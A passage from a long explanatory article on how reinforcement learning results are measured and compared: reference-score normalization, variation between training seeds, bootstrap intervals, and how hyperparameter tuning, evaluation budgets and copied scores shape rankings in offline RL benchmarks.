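| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |

Humans lead on the best attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 on the average attempt and Qwen 3.8 Max on improvement. The comparison of best attempts favours the humans, since Li and colleagues selected the human with the highest peak score in each game from 21 to 30 participants. Subtracting an agent's early score from its late score cancels the lower reference, as subtracting one algorithm's score from another's does, so the references affect the improvement figures only through the range between the upper and lower references.

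### Measuring against the best possible score

An upper reference point based on the best possible score would not depend on who played. For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues recommend using estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores in each game as reference points, instead of PPO's scores.

Jordan and colleagues point out that normalizing by a task's lowest and highest possible scores can still produce results that are hard to compare. On a task with possible scores from −100 to 10, where random play gets about 0, a random agent's normalized score is about 0.91. On another task, with scores from 10 to 1,000, random play gets about 20, which normalizes to about 0.01. An agent that has learned nothing will therefore seem to have nearly solved the first task and made almost no progress on the second. Using random play as the lower reference fixes this, but it also reduces the first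 task's range from 110 to 10, so each raw point on that task counts 11 times as much in a mean.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows the best possible score for most interesting tasks. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* by first choosing the lowest possible cost and then constructing a task that has it.

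In a small example without random noise, let *s* be an object's distance from its target and *a* the agent's action. Each step adds a penalty of *s*² + *a*², and each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. We choose 2*s*² as the lowest possible total penalty. Solving the equations backwards then gives a task in which the next distance is 1.247*s* + *a* and the best action is −0.802*s*.

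We can check the answer by adding up the costs:

1. The current distance costs *s*².
2. The action costs (0.802*s*)², or about 0.643*s*².
3. The object is now 0.445*s* from the target. By our choice, the lowest future cost from there is 2 × (0.445*s*)², which is worth about 0.357*s*² after multiplying by 0.9.
4. The total is 2*s*², as intended.

An agent that always chose the action −*s* would have a total cost of about 2.12*s*², which is 6% above the minimum. That figure doesn't depend on a human tester or on any other algorithm.

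Ibrahim and colleagues do the same for larger systems with random noise, including a robot arm with several joints and a vehicle that responds to commands after a delay. They can add complicated interactions between the parts and still know the best policy. They call the distance from the minimum cost an "optimality gap", but Agarwal and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, whose target may be far from optimal.

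A known optimum shows how much room for improvement is left on a task, but not how much that task should count in an average. Scores on two tasks may be on very different scales, so researchers still have to divide them by something before combining them, and the choice of divisor again sets the weights. The method also works only for tasks that researchers construct to have a known optimum, so it can't provide the best possible score for Breakout or HalfCheetah.

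## How much of a reported gain is variation between training runs?

An algorithm's score on a task is an average over a few training runs, and a new set of runs would give a different average. The comparisons so far have ignored this variation. When two methods are close and each has only three to five runs, the variation can be as large as the reported gain, but it is usually too small to explain a very large gain.

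### Why two runs of the same algorithm differ

Random differences between runs start small but grow because the agent learns from data its own policy produces. An agent that finds a reward early by chance will return to that part of the game, collect more data there and improve further. Another agent may take much longer to find the same reward, or never find it.

*GzDRL* (2026) used PPO to teach a simulated robot to hover, in a simulator designed to give exactly repeatable results. Five runs with the same seed produced matching learning curves, while five runs with different seeds spread widely. Most researchers can't repeat a run so exactly. Agarwal and colleagues trained an Atari agent called DER 100 times, then 100 more times with the same seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because graphics chips don't always carry out the arithmetic in the same way. Even if it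 were exactly repeatable, a result from one seed wouldn't show how well an algorithm works in general, which is what researchers want to know.

The scores from different runs often form separate clusters instead of a bell curve. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent new learning algorithms, gives an example from MountainCar, a simple driving task. In each run, the agent either learns to reach the goal, for a return of about −130, or fails, for a return of exactly −200. The same algorithm averaged −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten. Two of the first three runs had failed, compared with two of the later ten. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one in ten sets of three runs will include at least two failures.

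Variation between runs can be much larger. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) studies agents that operate a graphical interface, and one of its training methods produced success rates from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds. An earlier draft had treated a single run, which succeeded in 0 of 14 attempts, as showing a limit on what the method could do, but that claim did not hold when the experiment was replicated.

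### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, gave the best-known early demonstration of how much training runs can vary. They trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average as if it were a separate algorithm. The two curves were far apart. A t-test, averaged over the course of training, gave a p-value of 0.0016, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence of a real difference.

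The experiment shows that such a gap can arise by chance, but it doesn't show how often. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and one of them puts the five best runs together. Most of the other splits would produce a smaller gap.

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported a similar result for TRPO and another algorithm, DDPG, using random groups of five. It also pointed out that several codebases included tools for finding the best seed. A researcher could use such a tool to make a new method look better than a rival without improving it. Henderson and colleagues found that some papers reported only the best few of several training runs.

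### A hundred runs of five Atari agents

Agarwal and colleagues measured the variation between training runs on Atari 100k. They trained five influential agents, DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR, 100 times on each of the 26 games. Each run's score was its average over 100 episodes after training. With a version of DrQ that used standard test settings and a second set of DER runs, they trained 18,200 agents in total, which took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

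To imitate a paper with five runs, they drew five of an agent's 100 runs at random, averaged their scores for each game and took the median over the 26 games. They repeated this 100,000 times to see the range of medians such a paper could have reported. Several published medians were far too high or too low. For example, OTR's published median was higher than DER's, but the larger experiment suggests DER is the better agent.

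With five runs, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ went from −9 to 18 percentage points, so it was unclear which agent was better. The interval for DrQ's lead over DER went from 1 to 21 points, which put DrQ ahead but left it unclear whether its lead was trivial or large.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assume are plenty. They also compared SPR with an imaginary agent whose scores were a fixed percentage higher. It took 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement in the median and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

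With few runs, the median can also be wrong on average, not only in individual experiments. Suppose an agent always scores 10 in one game and 30 in another. In a third game it scores 0 in half of its runs and 60 in the other half, so its true average there is 30, and the median of the three true averages is also 30. But a researcher with one run per game will find a median of 10 half the time and 30 the other half, for an average of 20. The error can also go the other way. If the agent always scored 50 in the first game, the researcher's median would average 40, while the median of the true averages would still be 30.

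SPR's expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, or 3 percentage points. SPR's average lead over DrQ was 0.08, so this bias was more than a third of the gain. The bias varies in size and direction between agents, so it doesn't cancel when researchers compare two of them. The interquartile mean (IQM) is much less biased. With three runs, SPR's expected IQM was off by 0.006, while its expected median was off by 0.05.

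Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined published results in other suites. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to beat. The researchers concluded that many of the reported improvements there came from chance. In Procgen, UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of doing better than PLR, an earlier method it was supposed to improve on.

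Random variation can also hide real gains. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it. A non-significant difference with five runs is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

An agent can get worse during training as well as better, so its score also depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the agent, researchers test. The CURL paper reported the highest of ten scores measured during training. It compared this with DER scores that were not the best of ten, and CURL came out ahead. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same best-of-ten rule to DER, its score rose far above CURL's published one. Their comparison of the two agents at the end of training also strongly favoured DER.

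Taking the best of several tests inflates a score even if the agent's true ability never changes. Suppose its test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 5. The highest of ten independent scores will be about 48 on average. More training runs don't remove this error. CURL's published score was based on 20 runs, more than almost any other result on Atari 100k.

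Agarwal and colleagues argue that researchers who report the best of several training runs are testing the procedure "train several agents and keep the best", and need to repeat that whole procedure many times to find out how well it works. This is their reply to the defence that someone using the algorithm in practice could also keep the best of several agents.

In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) tested a standard algorithm on simulated control tasks. They found that two common practices, reporting the last policy and reporting the best from a few periodic tests, could each select a policy considerably worse than the best one in the run. They recommend choosing a policy through separate validation tests, with a limit on the computation those tests use.

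Researchers can avoid most of the inflation by choosing a checkpoint with one set of test episodes and measuring its score with another. *RLDISCOVER* did something similar with the algorithms its system had selected. On seven of nine tasks, the new scores were lower than the ones used to select the algorithms. For a fair comparison, the rival method has to go through the same procedure.

### Calculating a bootstrap interval

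Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible values with every average. Their method is the *stratified bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary between experiments by drawing repeatedly from the runs that researchers already have. For an agent with ten runs on each of 26 games, it works like this:

1. For the first game, draw ten scores at random from the ten runs. Put each score back after drawing it, so some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
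2. Do the same for each of the other games separately. This is the "stratified" part, and it ensures that every game still has ten scores.
3. Calculate the IQM, or whichever summary the paper uses, from these 260 scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

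Researchers can compare two agents by calculating the difference between them in each repetition and finding the interval for that difference. This is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because those intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference.

With three runs, the interval is too narrow, partly because the bootstrap can only draw scores that occurred in the original runs. An agent that fails in one run out of five has a 51% chance of not failing in any of three runs, in which case none of the 50,000 repetitions will include a failure. The three scores also tend to lie closer to their own average than to the true one. For a simple mean, this alone makes the bootstrap's standard error about 18% too small with three runs, but only 5% too small with ten.

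*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for training agents under safety constraints, reports results from 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two tasks, the interval from all 20 runs was wider than the interval from the first three, because those three happened to give similar results.

Combining many games makes intervals more reliable, because an interval that is too narrow for one game matters less when there are 25 others. Agarwal and colleagues tested their method against 200 runs of DER and found that it gave good intervals for the median and IQM with about ten runs per game. Single-game intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games 30 were not enough.

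These intervals show how much results would vary if researchers trained the same agents again on the same games. The intervals became much wider when Agarwal and colleagues also drew the games at random to estimate performance on a different selection of games.

### What normalization does to the noise

In a single game, normalization doesn't make a difference between two agents any more or less certain, because it divides both the difference and the run-to-run variation by the same reference range. But it does affect which games contribute most of the noise to an average across games.

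Suppose an agent's Boxing score has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Normalizing by human scores turns this into 42 percentage points with the newer table of human scores and 119 with the older one. In a mean over 26 games with five runs each, Boxing alone would add a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points with the newer table and 2.0 with the older one. A researcher using the older table could see a gain of two percentage points in the mean just because one agent had a few lucky runs of Boxing. The median and IQM limit this effect when Boxing is among an agent's highest scores.

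The reference scores are estimates too, although papers treat them as exact. The original Atari tester played only about 20 episodes per game. In D4RL's locomotion tasks, the expert score is an average over three training runs of SAC, and there is no reason to think SAC varies less between runs when it is used as the reference. If those three runs had averaged 10% higher on HalfCheetah, a policy that now scores 100 would score 91.

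Training more agents doesn't reduce this error, which directly affects any claim that an agent is "above expert" or "above human".

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper about the limits of benchmarking, show how to allow for this uncertainty when the reference is another algorithm. To get the lowest plausible normalized score, they divide the agent's lowest plausible return by the reference algorithm's highest, after subtracting the minimum possible return from both. For the highest plausible score, they do the opposite. (Scott Jordan also led the earlier work on performance percentiles.)

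For example, suppose the minimum return is 0, the agent's true average lies between 45 and 55, and the reference algorithm's lies between 90 and 110. If we treat the reference as exactly 100, the normalized score is between 0.45 and 0.55. If we allow for its uncertainty, the score is between 45/110 and 55/90, or about 0.41 and 0.61, an interval twice as wide. Jordan and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way were much wider than their bootstrap intervals.

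### How many runs do papers report?

According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. In *AdaStop* (2023), Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues counted the runs in 18 papers from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning that used MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind HalfCheetah and Hopper. Eleven papers had three to five runs, and only three had more than ten. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) found that five was the most common number of seeds in offline learning with several agents, and that some papers did not report the number.

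More recently, *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. Of these, 38 (58%) did not discuss multiple training runs at all, six dealt with variation only partly, and 22 reported several runs and analyzed how much they varied. These papers mostly apply existing methods to a security problem, so the figures may be worse than for papers that introduce new algorithms. The reviewers recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

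### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends mainly on the size of the gain compared with the variation between runs. For two methods with the same standard deviation, the usual formula for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain is roughly:

**runs per method = 15.7 × (standard deviation / gain)²**

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to reinforcement learning for language models, using a measured standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

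A standard deviation of 5 points is not unusually high. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes the variation between seeds in its offline learning tasks as small, with average variances of 0.0025 to 0.0043 in four environments, or standard deviations of 5 to 6.6 percentage points. This hardly matters for the wide differences between hyperparameter settings that the paper studies. But with this much variation, detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 to 27 runs per method.

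Testing each trained agent for longer takes less compute than training more agents, but it may not help much. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared networks with and without memory on tasks in a simulated grid world. With one test per run, detecting a 5-point gap required 43 seeds. Testing each agent three times reduced this only to 36, because most of the variation came from real differences between the trained agents. The observed gap was 25 points, and the network with memory won on 29 of 30 seeds, so a handful of runs would probably have been enough to detect it.

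Extra runs can also leave a result almost unchanged. *ACSAC* (2026) presents a method that learns from recorded data and then from practice, and reports results on OGBench tasks. When the number of seeds was doubled from four to eight, the reported average for each group of tasks moved by no more than about one percentage point. Some of this stability was inevitable, since several averages were already at or near 100% and the eight seeds presumably include the original four.

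Agarwal and colleagues argue that researchers can work with three to ten runs if they report bootstrap intervals, use the IQM and show the full distribution of scores. They point out that even five runs on more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor, so requiring 100 runs would exclude most research groups.

Jordan and colleagues are more pessimistic and advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew thousands of smaller experiments from these runs and checked how often the intervals contained the true value. At 100 runs, the intervals were still about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could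 take hundreds or thousands of runs per task unless one was clearly ahead.

The two groups disagree partly because they set different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether one agent's 95% interval contained its true score. Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, so they divided the 5% error allowance by the 112 combinations of algorithm and task. Each interval then needed about 99.96% confidence, and ten runs provide very little information about such rare outcomes. Jordan and colleagues also averaged all the scores, including the failures that an IQM can leave out. Ten runs may therefore be enough to estimate one agent's IQM reasonably well on Atari 100k, but far too few to rank eight similar algorithms.

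Mathieu and colleagues suggest deciding the number of runs as the results come in. Their test starts with, for example, five runs of each algorithm and adds five more until it finds a difference or reaches a limit. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch would produce too many false discoveries, so theirs uses stricter thresholds. On HalfCheetah, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO. On Hopper, it took ten runs to separate SAC from DDPG and TRPO, and 30 runs did not separate it from PPO. The method works on one task at a time, and they consider combining such comparisons across many games an open problem.

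All these calculations take the hyperparameters as given, although tuning can change the scores even more. A benchmark also can't show why a method won, however many runs it includes, so Jordan and colleagues want researchers to rely more on controlled experiments about how an algorithm works. In one example, they tested whether starting some episodes in rarely visited parts of a small four-room grid would improve an agent's behaviour throughout the grid, not just along its usual route. It did, and the experiment used 100 runs of each method, which took little compute. In their survey of 144 papers from a major 2022 conference, 91% included a benchmark comparison and 35% included an experiment of this kind. They would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea also works outside a controlled setting, but not as the only evidence that it is correct.

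## How much of a difference between papers is tuning and protocol?

Tuning and test conditions can account for more of the gap between two published scores than the algorithms do. Extra training runs don't correct for this, because each one uses the same settings and rules. The best evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, where several groups have retrained published methods under shared conditions and found different rankings.

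### What happened when one group tuned everything

Omi and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, which took nearly a million GPU hours. Half the datasets come from Atari games, and the rest from mazes, robot hands and arms, and simulated bodies. For most algorithm-dataset pairs, they tried about 200 hyperparameter combinations and tested each final policy over 100 episodes.

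They also ran the original code for five of the algorithms, with the settings its developers recommended or had used on the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets in both sets of results, the tuned versions scored much higher. IQL, a method that learns how good actions are without evaluating any that are missing from the data, was behind BCQ with the published settings but ahead of it on both the IQM and the optimality gap after tuning.

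The researchers used simulator scores to find good settings for the tuned versions. This advantage helps explain why their scores rose, but not why IQL overtook BCQ, since both methods had it.

Another of their experiments compared three ways of choosing settings for six algorithms across 25 environments. A score of 1 matches the average return in the dataset, which they define as expert performance.

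| How the settings were chosen | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in d3rlpy, a widely used library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Typical good values from other environments | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Best quarter of the settings tried on the dataset itself | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The same six algorithms therefore look either about half as good as their data or nearly as good as it, depending on who set them up. Differences between tuned algorithms can be far smaller. On the MuJoCo locomotion and control tasks, at least seven of the ten tuned algorithms had an IQM between 1.01 and 1.04, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than most of the gaps between them. A researcher who tuned any one of these methods and left the others on default settings could probably report a large improvement.

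### Settings compared with seeds

For 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, Omi and colleagues also compared how much scores varied between hyperparameter settings with how much they varied between seeds when the settings were fixed. Scores varied more between settings in 92% of the pairs, or 83% after the researchers removed outlying settings.

These percentages depend on how wide the search was. For most algorithms, it included learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, and a competent researcher would quickly discard many of the combinations. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between settings as between seeds. Tuning therefore matters most for a method that nobody has tuned properly. Running such a method with 100 seeds would make the estimate of its score more precise but would not correct for the poor tuning.

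On the non-Atari datasets, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried. The ranking of algorithms took longer to settle, presumably because small late gains can reorder algorithms whose scores are close. Someone who tries only that many settings can therefore find good ones for each algorithm and may still not know which algorithm is best.

### Why simple copying moved up

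Behavioural cloning, which copies the actions in the data, often comes near the bottom of published rankings. In this study it finished near the middle on the non-Atari datasets. On Atari, a version that copies only the better episodes came first with an IQM of 0.99, and plain cloning came second with 0.95. CQL, which gives low estimates for actions missing from the data, scored 0.91, and BCQ scored 0.05. The top three scores are too close to rank, since each is uncertain by about 0.1.

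Tuning is probably only part of the explanation. The Atari data for each game came from a single trained agent, so copying that agent accurately is enough to score about 1. The MuJoCo datasets also came from one policy each, whereas D4RL includes mixtures of good and bad play. Plain cloning did much worse in AntMaze, where the robot often has to combine parts of several recorded routes. Its IQM there was 0.22, compared with 0.88 for ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions. ACT ranked first across the non-Atari datasets.

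### The hidden budget in offline learning

The easiest way to choose an offline algorithm's hyperparameters is to train a policy with each of 30 settings, test all 30 in the simulator and report the best. This breaks the rule against using the environment before training has finished. A hospital could not choose them this way, because every test would mean treating patients with a policy of unknown quality.

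Fu and colleagues anticipated the problem when they introduced D4RL. They warned that tuning in the simulator leads to overly optimistic expectations, and split the tasks into some for tuning and others for final evaluation. For example, researchers could tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but had to test on Hopper and a four-legged Ant without further changes. For the robot hand, they could tune on the pen and door tasks and test on the hammer and ball tasks.

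This split had little effect on practice. Even the D4RL paper reports no scores for Ant or the special evaluation mazes, although its experiments mostly used default settings and so involved little tuning. Later papers commonly tune on the same datasets they report results for. ReBRAC, one of the strongest recent offline methods, has different recommended settings for different D4RL datasets.

The experiment with three ways of choosing settings suggests how much access to the simulator raises scores. Tuning on the target environment gave an IQM of 0.93, while settings carried over from other environments, much as Fu and colleagues intended, gave 0.70. The lower figure is the realistic one for someone who can't test a policy before using it.

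### Counting the policies tested

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, proposed reporting how an algorithm's score depends on the number of policies a researcher can test, which they call the *online evaluation budget*. A budget of 1 means choosing one trained policy without testing any alternatives.

The tuning budget can determine which method wins. Suppose method A scores 50 with any settings, while method B has ten possible settings and scores 80 with one of them and 40 with the other nine. If we pick one setting at random, B averages 44 and loses. If we test all ten and keep the best, B scores 80 and wins.

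For budgets in between, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov estimate the expected best score from a search that has already taken place. With *N* policies sorted from worst to best and a budget of *B*, the formula is:

**expected best = the sum over *i* of scoreᵢ × [(*i*/*N*)ᴮ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ᴮ]**

The term (*i*/*N*)ᴮ is the chance that all *B* random picks are no better than policy *i*. The bracket is therefore the chance that policy *i* is the best one picked. In the example, B's expected best score is 47.6 with two picks and 50.8 with three, so B overtakes A at a budget of three. Researchers can calculate this from the scores they already have from tuning, without any more training runs.

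Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the idea to published results from NeoRL, another offline benchmark. These are the expected returns in Hopper:

| Policies tested | Behavioural cloning | CQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | 1,325 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 | 1,605 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 1,742 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 | 1,826 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 | 1,986 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 | – |

NeoRL tried 30 settings for CQL and only three for behavioural cloning. CQL's best score is 30% higher than cloning's, and a typical paper would report only those two scores. When both methods are given the same number of settings, cloning scores higher, and its best score also beats the expected best for CQL with four. More settings might have improved cloning too, so the table can't show which method would win with 30 each.

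In Walker2d, too, CQL was ahead of a method called PLAS only until the budget reached nine or ten policies. A curve of scores against budgets lets readers find the scores for their own budget, which they can't do from a single best score.

### Counting the episodes

Luck affects each episode, so one test may not show how good a policy is. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, therefore count episodes in the environment instead of policies tested. They also argue that a method should consist of an algorithm and a fixed range for each hyperparameter. Researchers who change the range for every dataset are in effect testing a different method each time.

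Their procedure simulates a researcher with a limited number of trial episodes:

1. Choose 20 sets of hyperparameters at random from the method's range, and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and record the scores.
3. Draw eight of the 20 policies at random. A selection rule, known as a bandit algorithm, then decides which one to try next. It favours policies that have scored well so far or have had few trials. Each trial reveals the score from one recorded episode.
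4. After each trial, pick the policy that looks best and note its true average, which the selection rule can't see.
5. Repeat the last two steps 500 times with new draws and average the results.

Each method gets a curve instead of a single score. The left side of the curve shows the performance a user can expect after a few trial episodes, and the far right corresponds to the unlimited tuning behind most published results.

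Jackson and colleagues tested ten existing algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC was best for at least part of the curve on five datasets, and IQL on four.

They also found that more testing can temporarily make the choice worse. Some of the ReBRAC policies for Hopper had mediocre averages but occasionally scored very high. If each of the eight policies was tested for only one episode, one of these could easily look like the best. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's calculation can't show this effect because it is based on the assumption that each test reveals a policy's true quality.

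Jackson and colleagues then combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new method, TD3-AWR. It beat ReBRAC along the whole curve on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven. However, they chose which methods to combine after seeing results on these same nine datasets. A test on new datasets, similar to D4RL's original split, would be stronger evidence that the method works in general.

### How a results table comes together

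As with Atari, researchers in offline reinforcement learning often copy scores for competing methods from earlier papers. These comparisons are sound only if the test conditions match. D4RL has several versions of its datasets, and Omi and colleagues note that papers sometimes copy version 0 results into comparisons on version 2.

The table below shows why that matters. It compares Fu and colleagues' original scores with the ones Jackson and colleagues got from their own implementations:

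| Dataset | Cloning, 2020 | Cloning, 2025 | CQL, 2020 | CQL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.1 | 42.5 | 44.4 | 63.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 53.6 | 98.7 | 12.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 11.3 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 79.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 6.4 | 108.1 | 111.0 | 88.9 |

The names of the methods and datasets are the same in both years. New versions of the datasets probably explain much of the change in the cloning scores, because cloning is so simple that little else could differ. For CQL, the code and settings may matter as much. Suppose a new method scores 110 on the current medium-expert data for Walker2d. Its developers would report an improvement of 104 points over cloning if they copied cloning's score from 2020, but about 2 points if they retrained it.

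*Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), shows how an ordinary comparison is assembled. The paper introduces DAMO, which learns a model of the environment from the data and uses it to generate extra experience. Its main table compares DAMO with eight rivals on 12 locomotion datasets, and the scores have three different origins:

- **Copied scores.** For six rivals, Zhou and colleagues used published results.
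- **Retrained rivals.** They trained the other two, MOPO and MOBILE, on version 2 of the datasets.
- **Their own method.** They trained DAMO on version 2 with four seeds, and reported its score at the end of training.

The paper describes the comparison as using version 2 throughout. But all 12 scores for AlgaeDICE, one of the rival methods whose scores were copied, match those in the original D4RL paper, which used the first versions. The mismatch hardly affects the conclusion here, because AlgaeDICE averages about zero, well below the leading methods.

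The hyperparameter settings matter more. Zhou and colleagues chose three hyperparameters for DAMO separately for each of 12 datasets, and used ten of the 54 combinations that their listed values allow. They don't report how many combinations they tried or how they chose between them, and they list no such settings for the two retrained rival methods.

DAMO's closest rival is MOBILE, one of the two methods retrained for the comparison. The printed averages are 74.4 for DAMO and 72.2 for MOBILE, but the 12 individual scores average 74.1 and 73.2, which reduces DAMO's lead to about 1 point. MOBILE scored only 57.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data, where the other four rivals that learn a model all scored at least 89. A score of 70 there would have given MOBILE the higher average. The table is therefore only weak evidence that DAMO is better than MOBILE, though it is good evidence that the two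 are competitive.

Zhou and colleagues are more open than many researchers, since they say which scores they copied and list DAMO's settings. According to Jackson and colleagues, researchers typically compare new offline methods with scores quoted from earlier papers, as Zhou and colleagues did.

Copied scores can be far from what another group gets. The DAMO table lists a copied score of 97.2 for a method called COMBO on Hopper's medium data. Jackson and colleagues' version of COMBO averaged 3.1 over five runs on data of the same name. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Either the settings were very different or one of the implementations has a fault, and a reader who sees only one score can't tell that anything is wrong.

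### What shared code fixed

Denis Tarasov and colleagues built the CORL (Clean Offline RL) library to reduce such problems. Each algorithm is in a single file, which makes the code easier to understand. The developers tested the algorithms on a consistent set of D4RL versions and published logs of the final runs. Researchers who take their comparison scores from CORL can avoid mixing versions 0 and 2.

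The CORL library did not settle how much tuning each method should get. Omi and colleagues point out that it was meant to standardize the code, not to tune every algorithm thoroughly on every dataset. Behavior cloning ranked near the bottom in CORL's results but did better in Omi and colleagues' experiments. Readers also can't tell from standardized code how many simulator tests went into choosing the settings.

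Many offline algorithms are small modifications of earlier ones, but Jackson and colleagues found that in popular libraries the code for two related algorithms can differ in many other ways. This makes it hard to tell whether the new idea caused an improvement. They rewrote the code so that implementations of related algorithms differ only where the methods do.

Their versions are also much faster. Training CQL on a HalfCheetah dataset took 180 minutes with CORL and about ten with their code on the same kind of GPU. IQL's training time fell from 65 minutes to four. At those speeds, many groups could retrain competing algorithms instead of copying their scores.

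### Choosing the datasets

Even with perfect tuning, the winner depends on which datasets a paper includes. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of each size from their 57 non-Atari datasets and counted how often an algorithm other than ACT, the overall winner, came first on both the IQM and the optimality gap.

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
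| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was still about 10%. Published comparisons often use no more datasets than these subsets contain. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer, which treats learning from recorded episodes as sequence prediction, used 12 datasets for its non-Atari tests. Omi and colleagues searched their random draws and found one set of 12 on which ACT came first, another set of 12 on which BCQ came first, and a set of ten on which Decision Transformer came first, so an author could quickly find datasets that favor a particular method.

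These figures describe random choices, but researchers don't choose at random. Jackson and colleagues checked which D4RL tasks were used in the original papers for ten algorithms. All ten had been tested on locomotion, but only five on the full set of robot-hand tasks, three on the kitchen tasks and one on Maze2D. MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, which all learn a model of the environment, had been tested only on locomotion. Jackson and colleagues found that on the other tasks, none of the three ever ranked higher than sixth out of ten, and all did worse than behavioural cloning.

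The source of the data also affects how methods rank. Omi and colleagues grouped their datasets by source, such as people, hand-written controllers or trained agents. They measured how well the rankings from different groups agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. A ranking based on data from trained agents is therefore a poor guide to which method will learn best from human demonstrations.

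This also limits what we can conclude from ACT's overall win. Trained agents produced 32 of the 57 datasets and people produced only seven, and another method might well have won on a suite with a different mixture.

### Does equal tuning solve the problem?

Tuning every method equally removes the most obvious bias from a comparison, but researchers often don't do it. NeoRL, for example, tried 30 settings for CQL and three for cloning. When a table combines copied scores with new ones, readers can't check whether the methods were tuned equally.

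Trying the same number of settings for each method may also favour methods with fewer hyperparameters. Omi and colleagues searched over six hyperparameters for ACT, 11 for BCQ and 12 for VQ-BeT, another imitation method. About 200 trials cover a six-dimensional space much more thoroughly than a 12-dimensional one. The disadvantage may be smaller than these counts suggest, because on a typical dataset three hyperparameters accounted for most of the measured effect on the score.

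The hyperparameter ranges can be unequal too. Jackson and colleagues drew the same number of settings for each method, but took the ranges from the original papers. ReBRAC's developers had already tested it on five groups of D4RL tasks, so they had a chance to find ranges that work on all of them. MOPO's developers had tested it only on locomotion. Part of ReBRAC's advantage on the other tasks may therefore come from tuning done years earlier, which the tuning budget doesn't include.

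Finally, the amount of tuning can affect which method looks best, even when every method gets the same amount. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared cloning, CQL and a third method, TD3+BC, on simulated tasks in finance, energy management and industrial control, giving each the same search budget. Cloning was competitive when only a few policies could be tested, but less so when more could be. Two papers that each tune all methods equally could therefore recommend different algorithms if one tries three settings per method and the other tries 30.

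## Which alignment results are reported on the same kind of two-point scale?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid causing harm. Several common alignment measures place a method between two reference scores, much as a human-normalized score places an agent between random play and a human tester.

### Performance gap recovered

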